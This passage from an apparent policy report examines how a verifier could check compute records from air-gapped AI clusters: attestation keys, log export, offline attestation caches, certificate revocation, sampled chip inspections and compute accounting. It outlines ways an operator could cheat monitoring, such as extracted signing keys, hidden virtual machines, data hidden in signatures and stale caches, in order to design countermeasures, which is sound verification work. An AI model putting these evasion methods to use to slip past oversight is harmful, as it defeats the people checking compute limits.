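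A dead chip is harder to check because it can't sign the inspector's number or report its counters. The verifier has only the records stored elsewhere, any hashes that other chips logged, and the chip itself, if the operator has kept it. The operator should have to keep every failed chip until the next visit. Without other evidence, the verifier can't rule out that the chip worked for weeks after its last surviving record before it failed or someone deliberately broke it.

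### How far to trust the key

Researchers with physical access to commercial processors have extracted attestation keys from them. An operator that did this to its own chips could sign false records on an ordinary computer while the real chips trained a model. The chain would be complete, the numbers would run in order and the verifier's random values would be in the right places. Changing keys and recording the starting ones would protect records made before the extraction, but not those made after it.

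Another risk is that the key's maker could forge reports. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes this risk for trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a chip that can attest to the software running in them. A few companies create or certify the keys, so anybody who controls that process can produce valid reports for a chip that did something else, or for no chip at all.

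Outsiders can't easily check these companies either. Chip designs, supply chains and factories are mostly closed, and if an auditor is let into a factory, everyone else has to trust the auditor. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on chipmakers based in one country. Under such a treaty, a rival government would have to trust NVIDIA that months of records from an offline cluster are genuine, with no live evidence to compare them with.

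Gloria Z is still fairly optimistic about fixing this. Projects such as OpenTitan publish designs for security chips, some of which are already in commercial products. Schemes could require keys from several parties, so that no single company could forge a report. They could also derive a chip's identity from tiny physical variations in the chip, so that the maker would not need to install a key. None of this helps much with the GPUs that offline sites already own. Baker and colleagues expect that insecure AI chips may need replacing, and that states could get around on-chip and off-chip monitoring until research progresses substantially.

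Firmware flaws are a bigger problem at an isolated site. Gloria Z argues that as soon as a flaw is fixed, auditors should treat machines on the old version as insecure. If a flaw became public on 10 March and the fix arrived with the inspector on 31 March, the verifier would have three weeks of records from firmware with a known flaw and no good way to tell whether the operator had exploited it.

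A log can also be complete and accurate but cover only part of the chip. Cloud operators often divide a machine into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and are isolated from each other. Gloria Z points out that an operator could attest to one virtual machine that follows the rules and start a second that doesn't. If an operator of 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 FLOP per second, diverted 1% of their capacity this way, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 116 days. The first virtual machine's records would still pass every check on the chain. Recording in the chip's firmware, which runs below the virtual machines, would reveal the second one if the verifier trusts the chipmaker's code.

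## Moving records out of an air-gapped site and verifying them

A complete and unaltered log still has to reach the verifier. The example cluster's 90-day batch of 129.6 million records (about 130 GB) could travel as follows:

1. Export: the site closes the batch, calculates its top hash and copies the records to a computer outside the cluster.
2. Security review: the operator's staff check the copy for secrets and authorise its release.
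3. Transfer: a person or a one-way link takes the records out.
4. Verification: the verifier checks the signatures, the hash chain, the firmware and the status of the chips' certificates.
5. Receipt: the verifier signs a statement of what arrived, and somebody carries it back in.

Governments already publish rules for reviewing data and taking it off classified computers. The full sequence, including the receipt, is this report's own sketch.

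### The operator's security review

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence agency, publishes its rules in full. Its *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) require a reviewer approved by the chief information security officer to authorise and digitally sign any data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. Staff then check that signature, look for classification markings that shouldn't be there and search all the text for keywords. Data that fails any of these checks is quarantined until someone decides whether to release it.

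The reviewer's signature shows only that the operator agreed to release the data. The verifier has to rely on the chips' own signatures to judge whether the records are true.

The rules set no time limit on quarantine, so an operator could leave a batch it would rather not release there for months. A reporting rule could require the operator to submit the top hash on the day the batch closes, and count the chip-time in any unreleased records as unexplained.

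US defence contractors work under similar rules. A disc from a classified system keeps the system's highest classification until a trained person completes a "high-to-low" procedure, according to the *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020) from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees contractors' security. The form permits plain text, HTML and three image formats. Compute records could qualify, since CSV and JSON files are plain text.

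*Trusted Download*, from DCSA's predecessor DSS, required a comprehensive review by a "knowledgeable user", who would need more than four years to read the whole batch at one record a second. Software would therefore have to check that every line has the expected fields and that every number falls in an allowed range, while a person examined the software, the totals and a sample.

Deliberate smuggling is harder to catch. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) points out that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid-looking data. Keyword searches alone therefore won't stop a determined insider. Filters can only reduce how much gets out, and they work best on simple, fixed formats.

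Compute records contain many hashes, which look like random characters, so someone could hide other data in their place. One 32-byte hash in each of 129.6 million records comes to 4.1 GB, enough to hold a model with 8 billion weights at four bits each. The reviewer can prevent this by recomputing every hash on a separate machine. Signatures are harder to check because many signature schemes use a random number, and malicious firmware could choose that number to encode a few bytes of a secret in each signature. A site that doesn't trust its chipmaker should require a scheme that doesn't use a random number.

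A reviewer may also object to one field, such as the name of a job. Deleting that field would break the hash chain and look like tampering to the verifier. Instead, the record could contain a hash of the job name while the name itself stays on site. The hash should also cover a secret random number, because otherwise the verifier could hash every likely name until one matched. If the field were a utilisation figure in whole percentages, the verifier would have only 101 values to try.

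### What can leave and what has to stay

The smallest useful export is the top hash plus one line of totals for each day. For a 90-day period, a person could read the 90 lines in a few minutes. The verifier could compare the totals with the cluster's capacity, but couldn't confirm them without the underlying records.

Records for individual chips reveal more. A surge in activity might show when a weapons laboratory was preparing for a test. Software hashes can also identify programs, because anyone with a copy of a program can hash it and search for a match. Firmware hashes are reported for this purpose, but hashes of everything on the cluster could reveal which published models the site uses.

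Model weights, code and training data would almost certainly fail a review at a classified site. The full memory copies would also be impractical to move, since they could total up to 7.2 PB over 90 days. The verifier would have to examine this evidence on site.

Baker and colleagues list five ways to reduce the risk of storing sensitive data for verification. They mainly discuss training data and users' prompts, so the right-hand column gives this report's own assessment of how each would work at an isolated laboratory.

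| Option from Baker and colleagues | At an isolated classified site |
|---|---|
| Exempt people who own small amounts of data | Little help, because the laboratory probably owns most of the data |
| Let data owners keep their own logs | Changes little if the owner is also the operator |
| Store the data only briefly, perhaps for days | Conflicts with monthly or quarterly collection |
| Encrypt the data and store it locally in a secure building | Practical now |
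| Store only a random sample | Practical if the verifier chooses the sample |

Sampling would save the most space. The example cluster makes about 90,000 memory copies in 90 days. The operator could send out their hashes, keep 900 copies that the verifier picks at random, and delete the rest, leaving at most 72 TB. A training run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation would produce about 29,000 of the copies, so the sample would include roughly 290 of them. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could manipulate a sample that the verifier picks while the work is running, but here the operator would have committed to every hash before the verifier picked.

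All five options leave the data with the operator or the data's owner rather than in a jointly controlled store. Baker and colleagues suggest examining the data on chips that keep it encrypted during processing, or on "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. They also describe a simpler arrangement for interviewing staff, in which both sides watch over a personal computer and the verifier may take away only a hash. A site could extend this to storage by keeping the memory copies in a room that neither side can open alone.

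### Four ways out

The simplest method is for staff to carry a disc or drive to an outside computer. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that passing removable media between two systems effectively bridges the air gap, and that attackers have broken into isolated networks this way. Malicious code could enter on one drive and copy secrets onto the next. Using a write-once disc that never returns to the site would prevent that cycle. The largest write-once Blu-ray discs hold 128 GB, so the batch would need two.

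A courier could take the same discs directly to the verifier, which keeps the records off the internet but adds travel time. The operator should encrypt the records so that only the verifier can read them, in case somebody steals or copies a disc on the way.

The data diode described earlier would let the site send records continuously. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) explains that a diode makes it harder for an attacker to break in and take data out along the same path. Diodes on SECRET and TOP SECRET networks must pass a high-assurance evaluation. These networks also need a cross domain solution, which filters everything passing between networks of different classifications and has separate paths in and out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), cautions against thinking of cross-domain security as a single appliance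 placed between two networks.

A slow link would limit any leak. The 90-day batch needs an average speed of only about 17 KB a second. At that speed, a model with 500 billion one-byte weights would take nearly a year to send, even if it replaced all the legitimate records. The sender can't tell whether a record arrived, because no acknowledgement can come back. The site could send everything twice, and the verifier could use the sequence numbers to find any records still missing.

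A resident inspector could examine the records inside the site and send out only a finding, but the operator would have to accept an outsider stationed near classified work. The inspector's laptop could also bring in malicious code, so the operator may prefer to supply one that both sides have checked.

| Route | Delay | Risk of secrets getting out | Risk of malicious code getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
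| Disc carried to an outside computer | Review time plus a few hours | Data hidden in a large batch | Low with write-once discs, high with reused drives |
| Disc taken by courier | Review time plus the journey | The same, plus loss or theft | The same |
| One-way outward link | Possibly minutes, if software does the review | A steady channel, but a slow one | Very low over the link |
| Resident inspector | Little or none before examination | What the inspector sees and remembers | The inspector's equipment |

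These delays are estimates. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes a cross-domain link that a US military computing agency now offers between its unclassified and classified software systems. Mohseni calls manual CD burning cumbersome and the link faster, but gives no times for either.

### Checking attestation with no connection

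If the records leave the site, the verifier can check them from an office with an internet connection. Checking the chips inside the site is harder. Each chip can supply its own certificates and signed measurements, but the inspector also needs the manufacturer to provide reference values for approved firmware and confirm that it has not revoked the chip's certificate.

NVIDIA provides reference values and certificate status through separate online services, and a third service performs the whole attestation check remotely. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the local verifier compares the measurements on the customer's own machine but still needs a connection to the first two services.

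Intel's Trust Authority service has the same limitation. It can check a server's processor and its NVIDIA GPUs together, and customers can choose a local GPU verifier, but Intel (2026) notes that the local verifier still depends on NVIDIA for all the supporting data. Intel also warns that a long delay can make the verifier's nonce expire before the check finishes. Evidence that takes a week to arrive by courier could therefore fail the check.

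NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends the company's Trust Outpost, an on-premises system that caches the reference values and certificate status, for air-gapped systems. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it, and the public description gives no refresh interval.

The server's main processor also needs supporting data, which expires 30 days after download according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*. A site that received fresh data only at quarterly visits would have expired data for about 60 of every 90 days. Intel's *Cache Management Flows* describes an offline mode for Intel's caching software, as well as a mode that fetches missing data from the internet when a request comes in.

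The manual work can be considerable. In *DCAP Offline Attestation*, a guide by the security company Fortanix to checking Intel processors offline, an administrator copies a different set of files to each server. The example cluster, with 1,250 eight-chip servers, would need 1,250 sets.

### How an old cache gives wrong answers

Suppose the site filled its cache on 1 March, a firmware flaw became public on 10 March and the inspector arrived on 31 March. The cache still lists the flawed firmware as approved, so every chip passes. If an honest operator had installed the corrected firmware on 20 March, its chips might fail because the cache has no reference value for the new version.

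NVIDIA's reference-value service doesn't specify how long a client should keep a copy of the values. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* notes that clients have to apply their own rules, although each response includes the date of its last update.

Even an up-to-date cache may not reflect recently disclosed flaws. Intel normally releases updated verification data about six to eight weeks after disclosing a flaw, so a flaw disclosed on 10 March might not affect the standard result until late April or early May. Customers can request the new data as early as the day of disclosure, and a verifier should do so.

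Some customers want to keep using old data for a while so they have time to install updates. Intel suggests that the easiest way to create this grace period is to download the new data without immediately loading it into the cache. An operator could use the same method to hide outdated firmware from an inspector. The manufacturer's signature prevents the operator from forging the data but not from presenting an old version, so the inspector should bring a fresh copy instead of relying on the operator's cache.

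### Certificate status on two dates

The chip certificate in Intel's example expires on 31 December 9999, so in practice only revocation can end its validity. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports whether a certificate's status is "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In its example, the answer is valid for 24 hours.

Suppose an operator extracts a chip's signing key on 8 March, NVIDIA finds out and revokes the certificate on 20 March, and the inspector collects the records on 31 March. If the verifier checks only the certificate's status on 31 March, it will reject honest records from the first week of March. If it checks only the status on the date written in each record, it will accept anything dated before 20 March, including forgeries, even one the operator wrote on 25 March and dated 5 March.

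The verifier therefore needs to know the status at signing and at collection. No published rule for compute reporting covers this, so the table is original.

| Status on the record's date | Status at collection | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Accept the signature |
| Good | Revoked | Accept only records that provably existed before the theft |
| Revoked | Revoked | Reject the signature |

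In the second case, the proof has to come from outside the chip, for example from a weekly top hash that the verifier received before 8 March. The reason for revocation also matters, since a manufacturer might revoke a certificate because a chip is faulty. Intel's example report has a field for the reason.

The service gives only the current status, so the verifier can't find out on 31 March what a chip's status was on 5 March. It should request the status of every chip each day and save the answers, which it can do from its own office without contacting the site. For 10,000 chips over 90 days, that is 900,000 answers, or about 1.8 GB at 2 KB each.

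### The receipt

The verifier should send a receipt as soon as it has confirmed the batch is complete, without waiting for the full analysis. The receipt would contain the top hash, the number of records, the dates they cover, any missing sequence numbers and the verifier's signature. The operator could then prove delivery if the verifier later lost the records. The operator would keep its copies until a second receipt confirmed the analysis was finished.

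The same piece of paper could carry a random value that selects the 900 memory copies to keep. Both sides would use an agreed formula to work out the selection from this value, so the verifier would not need to send a long list. The chips would also write the receipt's hash into the first record of the next batch, in place of the random value that an inspector would otherwise bring to start a new chain.

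The Australian rules require staff to scan anything they import manually for malicious and active content, which is easier with paper. A receipt that lists no missing records and carries a conventional 64-byte signature would fit on one sheet, and somebody could type it in by hand.

### How long each step takes

| Step | Published time | Assumption in the earlier deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Export | None | Not counted separately |
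| Security review and transfer | None | 5 days |
| Checking the records | None for AI clusters | 3 days |
| Returning a receipt | None | Not counted |

The published times are for the supporting data: 24 hours for the certificate status in NVIDIA's example, 30 days for Intel's processor data, and six to eight weeks for Intel's standard updates after a disclosure.

The security review has the greatest effect on the deadline for stopping a run. If the review and transfer took 10 days instead of five, the example cluster's collection interval at 40% utilisation would fall from 14 days to nine, and it would fall to zero if they took 19.

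A resident inspector, or a one-way link with automatic review, could cut those five days to almost nothing. At full speed, the example cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP in 11.6 days of 16-bit work. Analysis would take three of those days and the response seven, leaving 1.6 days. Daily checks could therefore stop a run that carried discs would reveal too late, however often they were collected.

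## Collecting reports during physical inspections

The records on a courier's disc can be complete and correctly signed even if the operator has opened the chips and copied their keys. But most such attacks damage the chip, and Shavit expects the damage to be nearly impossible to hide from someone who later examines it. Inspectors who visit an air-gapped site can therefore collect the stored records and check the hardware that produced them.

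### An inspection, step by step

Shavit describes checking each chip's serial number and log and looking for signs of tampering. The sequence below adds what an isolated site needs, and those additions are this report's own.

1. The operator gives the inspector a list of every AI chip on the site, with serial numbers and rack positions.
2. The inspector chooses chips from the list at random.
3. At the rack, the inspector compares each chip's serial number with the list. The chip also signs a random number that the inspector has brought, together with the number and hash of its latest record.
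4. The inspector copies the chip's stored log, including the hashes of any weight snapshots, and asks the operator for the memory copy and training records behind each hash.
5. The inspector examines the old seal, the casing and the parts of the chip that check its firmware.
6. The inspector fits a new seal and gives the chip a new random value, which opens the next chain of records.
7. Both sides sign a list of what the inspector checked and what is leaving the site.

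Inspectors check each serial number to confirm that the operator still has the chip and hasn't secretly sold it. The operator has to hand over its list of chips before inspectors draw the sample, or it could leave out the chips it had tampered with.

Neither side should be able to control which chips are picked. An operator would steer the choice away from a secret job, and a dishonest inspector might steer it towards the most sensitive rack. One solution is for each side to write down a secret number and hand over its hash. They then reveal both numbers and use the sum to pick the chips.

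The inspector must also be able to read the logs. Scher and colleagues point to START I, which required each side to share almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any playback equipment and format information needed to interpret it. An operator with its own log format would likewise have to supply whatever the inspector needs to read it.

A more drastic check is to cut some chips open. Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware. Its developers think that level isn't feasible yet. But destroying one chip at each fortnightly visit would use up only 26 of the example cluster's 10,000 chips a year.

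### On site or at a neutral place

Shavit suggests that operators who will not let inspectors in could send the sampled chips to a neutral inspection site. AI chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove, and the operator can take out the storage drives first.

Transport would reduce the cluster's computing time only slightly. Six randomly chosen chips would usually be in six different eight-chip servers, so transporting those servers would take 48 chips offline. If they were offline for 10 days, the cluster would lose 480 chip-days, or 0.16% of a month's capacity.

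A weapons laboratory may still refuse to let hardware that has handled classified data leave the building, or to take the servers back in case somebody has added a listening device. Replacing 48 chips a month would use up nearly 6% of the cluster's chips every year.

The operator could tamper with the servers after the draw but before transport, so someone from the verifier would still have to come to the gate and seal the crates on the day of the draw. A compromise would be an inspection room at the edge of the site, where staff would bring the servers. The inspector would never see the main hall, and the hardware would stay on the operator's land.

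### How many chips to inspect

The inspector doesn't have to examine every chip, only enough to find at least one that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit's formula for the number is:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
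| H | Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP |
| a | FLOP one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| C | Chips the operator has | 10,000 |
| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
| Tm | Length of the monitoring period | 30 days |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

For the example cluster, the calculation goes like this:

1. Doing 10^25 FLOP in 30 days takes at least 3,858 chips at full speed, or 38.6% of the cluster.
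2. A chip that worked on the run for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot from it.
3. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 36.7% chance of exposing the run, and a 63.3% chance of showing nothing.
4. Five chips would all show nothing 10.2% of the time, which just misses the target. Six would do so 6.5% of the time.

The inspector needs six chips. At 0.01 snapshots a day, only 26% of the chips in the run would hold a snapshot, and the inspector would need 22.

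Using fewer chips for longer wouldn't help the operator much. It could use 1,286 chips for 90 days, but the inspector would visit three times in that period, and the formula still gives six chips per visit. An inefficient run would be easier to catch. At 40% utilisation, it would occupy 96% of the cluster for the whole month, and checking a single chip would expose it 92% of the time.

Bigger and faster clusters need larger samples, because the run can hide in a smaller share of the chips.

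| Cluster and format | Chips to inspect at 0.1 snapshots a day | Chips to inspect at 0.01 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-class, 16-bit | 6 | 22 |
| 100,000 H100-class, 16-bit | 62 | 230 |
| 10,000 Rubin, 16-bit | 24 | 91 |
| 10,000 Rubin, 8-bit | 109 | 402 |

The 90% guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold, here 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Shavit corrects for this by halving H, which raises the sample for the example cluster to 12 chips, or 45 at the lower snapshot rate.

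The formula also assumes that the inspector always notices tampering. If the operator has disabled the log on every chip in the run and the inspector spots a doctored chip only half the time, the inspector would need to sample 11 chips from the example cluster. If the tampering is undetectable, no sample is big enough. No commercial chip takes weight snapshots yet, so an inspector in 2026 could use the sampling only to check serial numbers, seals and casings.

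### How many inspectors the world would need

Shavit used the formula in 2023 to estimate how many inspectors it would take to catch any run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere on Earth. The answer was roughly 232, compared with 280 active IAEA inspectors in 2021. It assumed:

- 10 million AI chips worldwide, more than five times the 2022 stock;
- chips three times as fast as an H100;
- a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end;
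- 0.1 snapshots per chip per day;
- 1,000 chips a year for each inspector.

The sample size depends on the total speed of all the chips, so Shavit's assumption amounts to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. It projects that the stock will grow two to three times in 2026. The table changes only Shavit's assumption about the stock.

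| Stock of AI chips | H100-equivalents | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit's 2023 assumption | 30 million | 232 |
| Running at the end of 2025 | 16 million | about 120 |
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | about 150 |
| End of 2026, if the stock doubles | 40 million | about 310 |
| End of 2026, if it triples | 60 million | about 460 |

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its stock estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while the table uses the H100's 16-bit speed, so a verifier worried about 8-bit training should double the new figures. At 0.01 snapshots a day, the number of inspectors would rise from 150 to 560.

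Isolated sites would require even more inspectors. An inspector might check 1,000 chips a year if the chips all arrived at one place. But if two inspectors spend three days, including travel, checking six chips at a remote laboratory, each averages one chip a day, or about 220 a year.

### Declarations filed before the visit

Nuclear inspectors have long had to check plants they can't watch all the time. In 2006, three researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory looked at plants that enrich uranium for power stations. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, were worried that an operator might secretly process extra uranium alongside its declared work. Their approach, which other nuclear plants already used for simpler checks, works as follows:

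1. Every day, the operator files a declaration in a "mailbox", such as a tamper-resistant computer.
2. The operator keeps the declared uranium cylinders on site for an agreed number of days.
3. Inspectors turn up at random, with little notice.
4. They open the mailbox and check that day's declaration against the cylinders in front of them.

The operator has to file its declaration before it knows whether inspectors will come that day. A false declaration would go unchecked on most days, but the operator can't predict which days inspectors will visit.

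Boyer and colleagues calculate the chance of catching undeclared production as:

chance = 1 − (1 − days of cheating ÷ days available)^(number of visits)

In one example, an operator has understated its plant's capacity by 20% and needs 19 days to make the IAEA's significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. It won't cheat during the two-week annual stocktake, which leaves 351 days when it might. Thirteen random visits a year give a 50% chance of catching it, which is the IAEA's goal for this material. At the time, inspectors visited such plants 17 to 21 times a year but had no means of detecting this kind of cheating.

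The method would suit an offline cluster because the mailbox doesn't need a network. IAEA (2014), a guide for countries that host inspections, allows a locked physical box for paper printouts, although the agency prefers an electronic mailbox with time stamps and digital signatures. A cluster's daily entry could list the number of chips on site, the jobs each group of chips ran and the top hash of the day's records, all on one sheet of paper. The box would need to stamp the date on each sheet as it went in. Otherwise, the operator could file a month's worth of sheets the night before a visit.

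Including firmware hashes in a daily entry would also stop an operator from installing the approved firmware just before an inspection, a trick Shavit warns about.

#### What inspectors check instead of uranium

An inspector at an enrichment plant can weigh a cylinder and measure its contents. Training a forbidden model doesn't change a chip's weight, so an inspector at an AI cluster has to check other things.

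| At an enrichment plant | At an offline cluster |
|---|---|
| Identify each cylinder by its number | Identify each chip by its serial number and signing key |
| Weigh the cylinder and measure its uranium | Match snapshots to declared models, and re-run part of the declared training |
| Operator holds cylinders until inspectors can check them | Operator keeps memory copies until inspectors can check them |
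| Look for undeclared cylinders attached to the machines | Look for undeclared jobs and unexplained snapshots |

A cluster can hold evidence much more easily than a plant can. Boyer and colleagues found that a plant would have to hold cylinders for 32 days if inspectors made six random visits a year, and for 11 days if they made 18. They favoured 10 to 14 visits as a compromise between the operator, which wants to ship its product, and the agency, which wants to save on travel. A cluster can keep memory copies for months while it carries on working, because they only take up disk space.

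Evidence is easier to hide in an AI cluster than in an enrichment plant. A cluster operator can stop a job in seconds, whereas a plant operator has to disconnect a cylinder and move it. Some enrichment plants have to admit inspectors within two hours of a request, and other short-notice visits can come with up to 48 hours' warning. Either would give a cluster operator plenty of time to save a secret training run and load a declared one. Boyer and colleagues suggest video surveillance to catch an operator removing cylinders during the notice period, but video can't show that a job has stopped.

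A random visit to a cluster mainly tests the records. If the operator ran a secret job on Monday and stopped it when the inspectors called on Thursday, Monday's entry would already be in the box, and it would either reveal the job or contradict the snapshots on the chips. Without trustworthy snapshots, the operator could file false entries and clear the chips before the inspection, and the inspectors might find nothing wrong.

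### Scheduled, random or continuous

The same formula gives the chance that at least one random visit falls during a secret run. If the example cluster runs at 40% utilisation, the run to 10^25 FLOP lasts 29 days. Nine random visits a year would then give a 52% chance of at least one falling during the run, and 28 visits would give a 90% chance. If the run took 12 days at full speed, it would take about 21 visits a year to reach similar odds to the first case and 69 to reach the second.

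Random visits, however, can't ensure that records are collected on time. The earlier calculation required the verifier to collect records from this cluster every 14 days. Twenty-six random visits a year average one every 14 days, but any given 14-day period has a 36% chance of passing without one. Twenty-six scheduled visits would meet every deadline, but the operator would know when to hide evidence of misreporting. A sensible arrangement would combine scheduled visits every two weeks, to collect the records, with nine random visits a year, to test whether the operator tells the truth between scheduled visits.

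Continuous presence removes the gaps between visits. Scher and colleagues want it for all large clusters under the agreement they propose, through some mix of inspectors, cameras and chip features. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes at least five people. The IAEA's guide describes a country where inspectors had to be present whenever reactor sites moved spent fuel into storage. When equipment broke down, they either went back to the office or waited, sometimes for weeks. The agency replaced them with cameras, remote monitoring, unannounced visits and an electronic mailbox in which operators announced transfers in advance. This saved everybody money and, according to the agency, kept the checks as effective. An air-gapped site could use cameras and unannounced visits but not remote monitoring, and inspectors would normally read its mailbox only when they arrived.

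### Cameras and seals that wait for the inspector

The IAEA has hundreds of unattended cameras and sensors in nuclear plants. It prefers to receive the data over a network, but the equipment can also store it on site until an inspector comes. The guide describes duplicate sensors, backup batteries and removable memory cards, because losing the data can force the agency to check the whole inventory again. Storage wouldn't be a problem at a cluster, since a camera that took one 200 KB picture a minute would need only about 26 GB for 90 days.

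Cameras and seals are meant to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken chain of evidence about an item since somebody last verified it. If an inspector counts 10,000 chips in March, and the cameras and seals show in June that nobody has removed any, the inspector doesn't need to count them again.

Metal seals would suit a storeroom of spare chips but would be a nuisance on 1,250 working servers, since technicians would break them with every repair. The IAEA also uses electronic seals that staff can open and close many times and that record each opening. On a rack door, such a seal would show when somebody opened the door, and a camera would show whether they took a server out. Some fibre-optic seals have a unique light pattern that inspectors can compare with a reference image on the spot.

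Anomalies can also have ordinary causes. According to the guide, failed seals are a common one, and staff have accidentally unplugged equipment or blocked a camera's view with a crane. An operator that breaks a seal to deal with a water leak should report the break at once. At an air-gapped site, it could phone and put a note in the mailbox.

Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, and note that data centres already have security cameras. They also want inspectors to check the buildings for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. The IAEA similarly compares nuclear plants with their drawings, usually once a year. Cameras and seals can show that the chips stayed in place, but inspectors have to use the records to find out what the chips computed.

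### Secrecy, cost and refusal

#### Secrecy

Companies have fought inspections before. In the 1990s, the US drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, and checking only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring.

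The IAEA protects sensitive information through managed access, in which the operator limits what inspectors see without defeating the purpose of the visit. The operator may set the inspectors' route or keep them away from certain equipment. At one site, security staff escort the inspectors, help them take the pictures they need without including anything sensitive, and then review the pictures with them. The agency can also leave its original photographs on site under seal, which would suit a classified cluster.

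Baker notes that states accepted more intrusive disclosures in nuclear arms control. Nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But missile inspectors mostly have to count and measure, while an inspector at a weapons laboratory would have to decide whether a computing job was the one the operator had declared, and the job itself may be secret. Managed access is much better at protecting other secrets in the building than at letting an inspector check a secret job. Harack and colleagues' best practices include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, and a laboratory could at least put its cluster in a separate building.

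#### Cost

Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now but labour-intensive. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres would be below or close to what states already accept for nuclear inspections.

That may be too optimistic for large isolated sites. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 locations, or a little over two per location. The example cluster would need 26 scheduled visits a year, so about 115 such clusters would need as many visits as the agency makes worldwide. The cheapest solution is to keep isolated clusters small enough for quarterly visits.

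#### Access refused

Inspectors can lose access altogether, sometimes for reasons unrelated to cheating. By the end of June 2025, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for safety reasons after military attacks (IAEA, 2025, report to the board). By that November, inspectors had returned to many of the unaffected facilities, but the Director General asked for more engagement to restore full inspections (IAEA, 2025, statement to the board). If the example cluster went unvisited for five months, it could do about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, five times the EU threshold.

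Shavit compares refusing an inspection to a company turning away its auditors, and would treat it as a sign of guilt. That works if the operator refuses, but not if a war or a flood has closed the site. Under Scher and colleagues' rule, which doesn't depend on blame, a country may keep using its AI chips only while supervision can verify that the use is safe. Cameras and seals would give returning inspectors a record of the closure, provided that their batteries and memory cards lasted.

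### What physical access can replace

Two groups have considered whether inspectors can make up for monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for international limits on AI development. Its paper *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more access for inspectors can often substitute for better technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and putting up cameras immediately.

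Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, agree that states could verify some agreements, such as one to pool AI resources, with existing hardware. But they think rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today. They think five years of serious effort could make such rules verifiable, using special verification hardware in data centres and a shared data centre that both sides have checked.

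The two positions are closer than they sound. The MIRI paper also expects most of its methods to need years of research, and the access it would use immediately shows where chips are. For an offline cluster, that shows whether hardware is missing or has been added, but not what the known chips were training.

One of MIRI's proposals would let inspectors address the second question partly by checking the cabling. The operator would wire its chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry a finished model's input and output text, but not the data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would check the wiring and seal it, without seeing any code.

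A single group of 128 H100s would need about two and a half years at full speed to do 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic (an original calculation), so quarterly visits would be more than enough. A laboratory that only runs trained models could accept this limit on group size, but one that also runs large physics simulations probably couldn't, because those need fast connections between many chips. The limit would also have to fall over time, since researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower links.

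## Accounting for every chip-hour and handling gaps

Inspectors who find all 10,000 chips in their racks still have to work out how the chips spent the past 90 days. Baker and colleagues describe a method for this called compute accounting. The verifier knows the cluster's capacity from the number of chips and their speed. The operator declares its jobs, idle time and downtime. The verifier tests these declarations and subtracts whatever it accepts:

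unexplained chip-time = capacity − accepted work − accepted idle time − accepted downtime

If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the verifier doesn't need to know what happened in it.

### A 90-day balance sheet

Suppose the example cluster belongs to a laboratory that trains models, runs them for its staff and simulates physics, and that the quarter goes badly:

- A rack of 32 chips fails and stays off for 25 days.
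- A power cut forces a restart, and the whole cluster is down for six hours.
- A storage fault destroys two weeks of records from 1,500 chips before anyone has copied them.

| Chip-days | Operator declares | Verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 360,000 | 347,000 |
| Inference | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Physics simulations | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Idle time | 92,200 | 92,200 |
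| Routine hardware failures | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Failed rack | 800 | 800 |
| Restart | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Lost records | 21,000 | 0 |
| Total | 900,000 | 866,000 |

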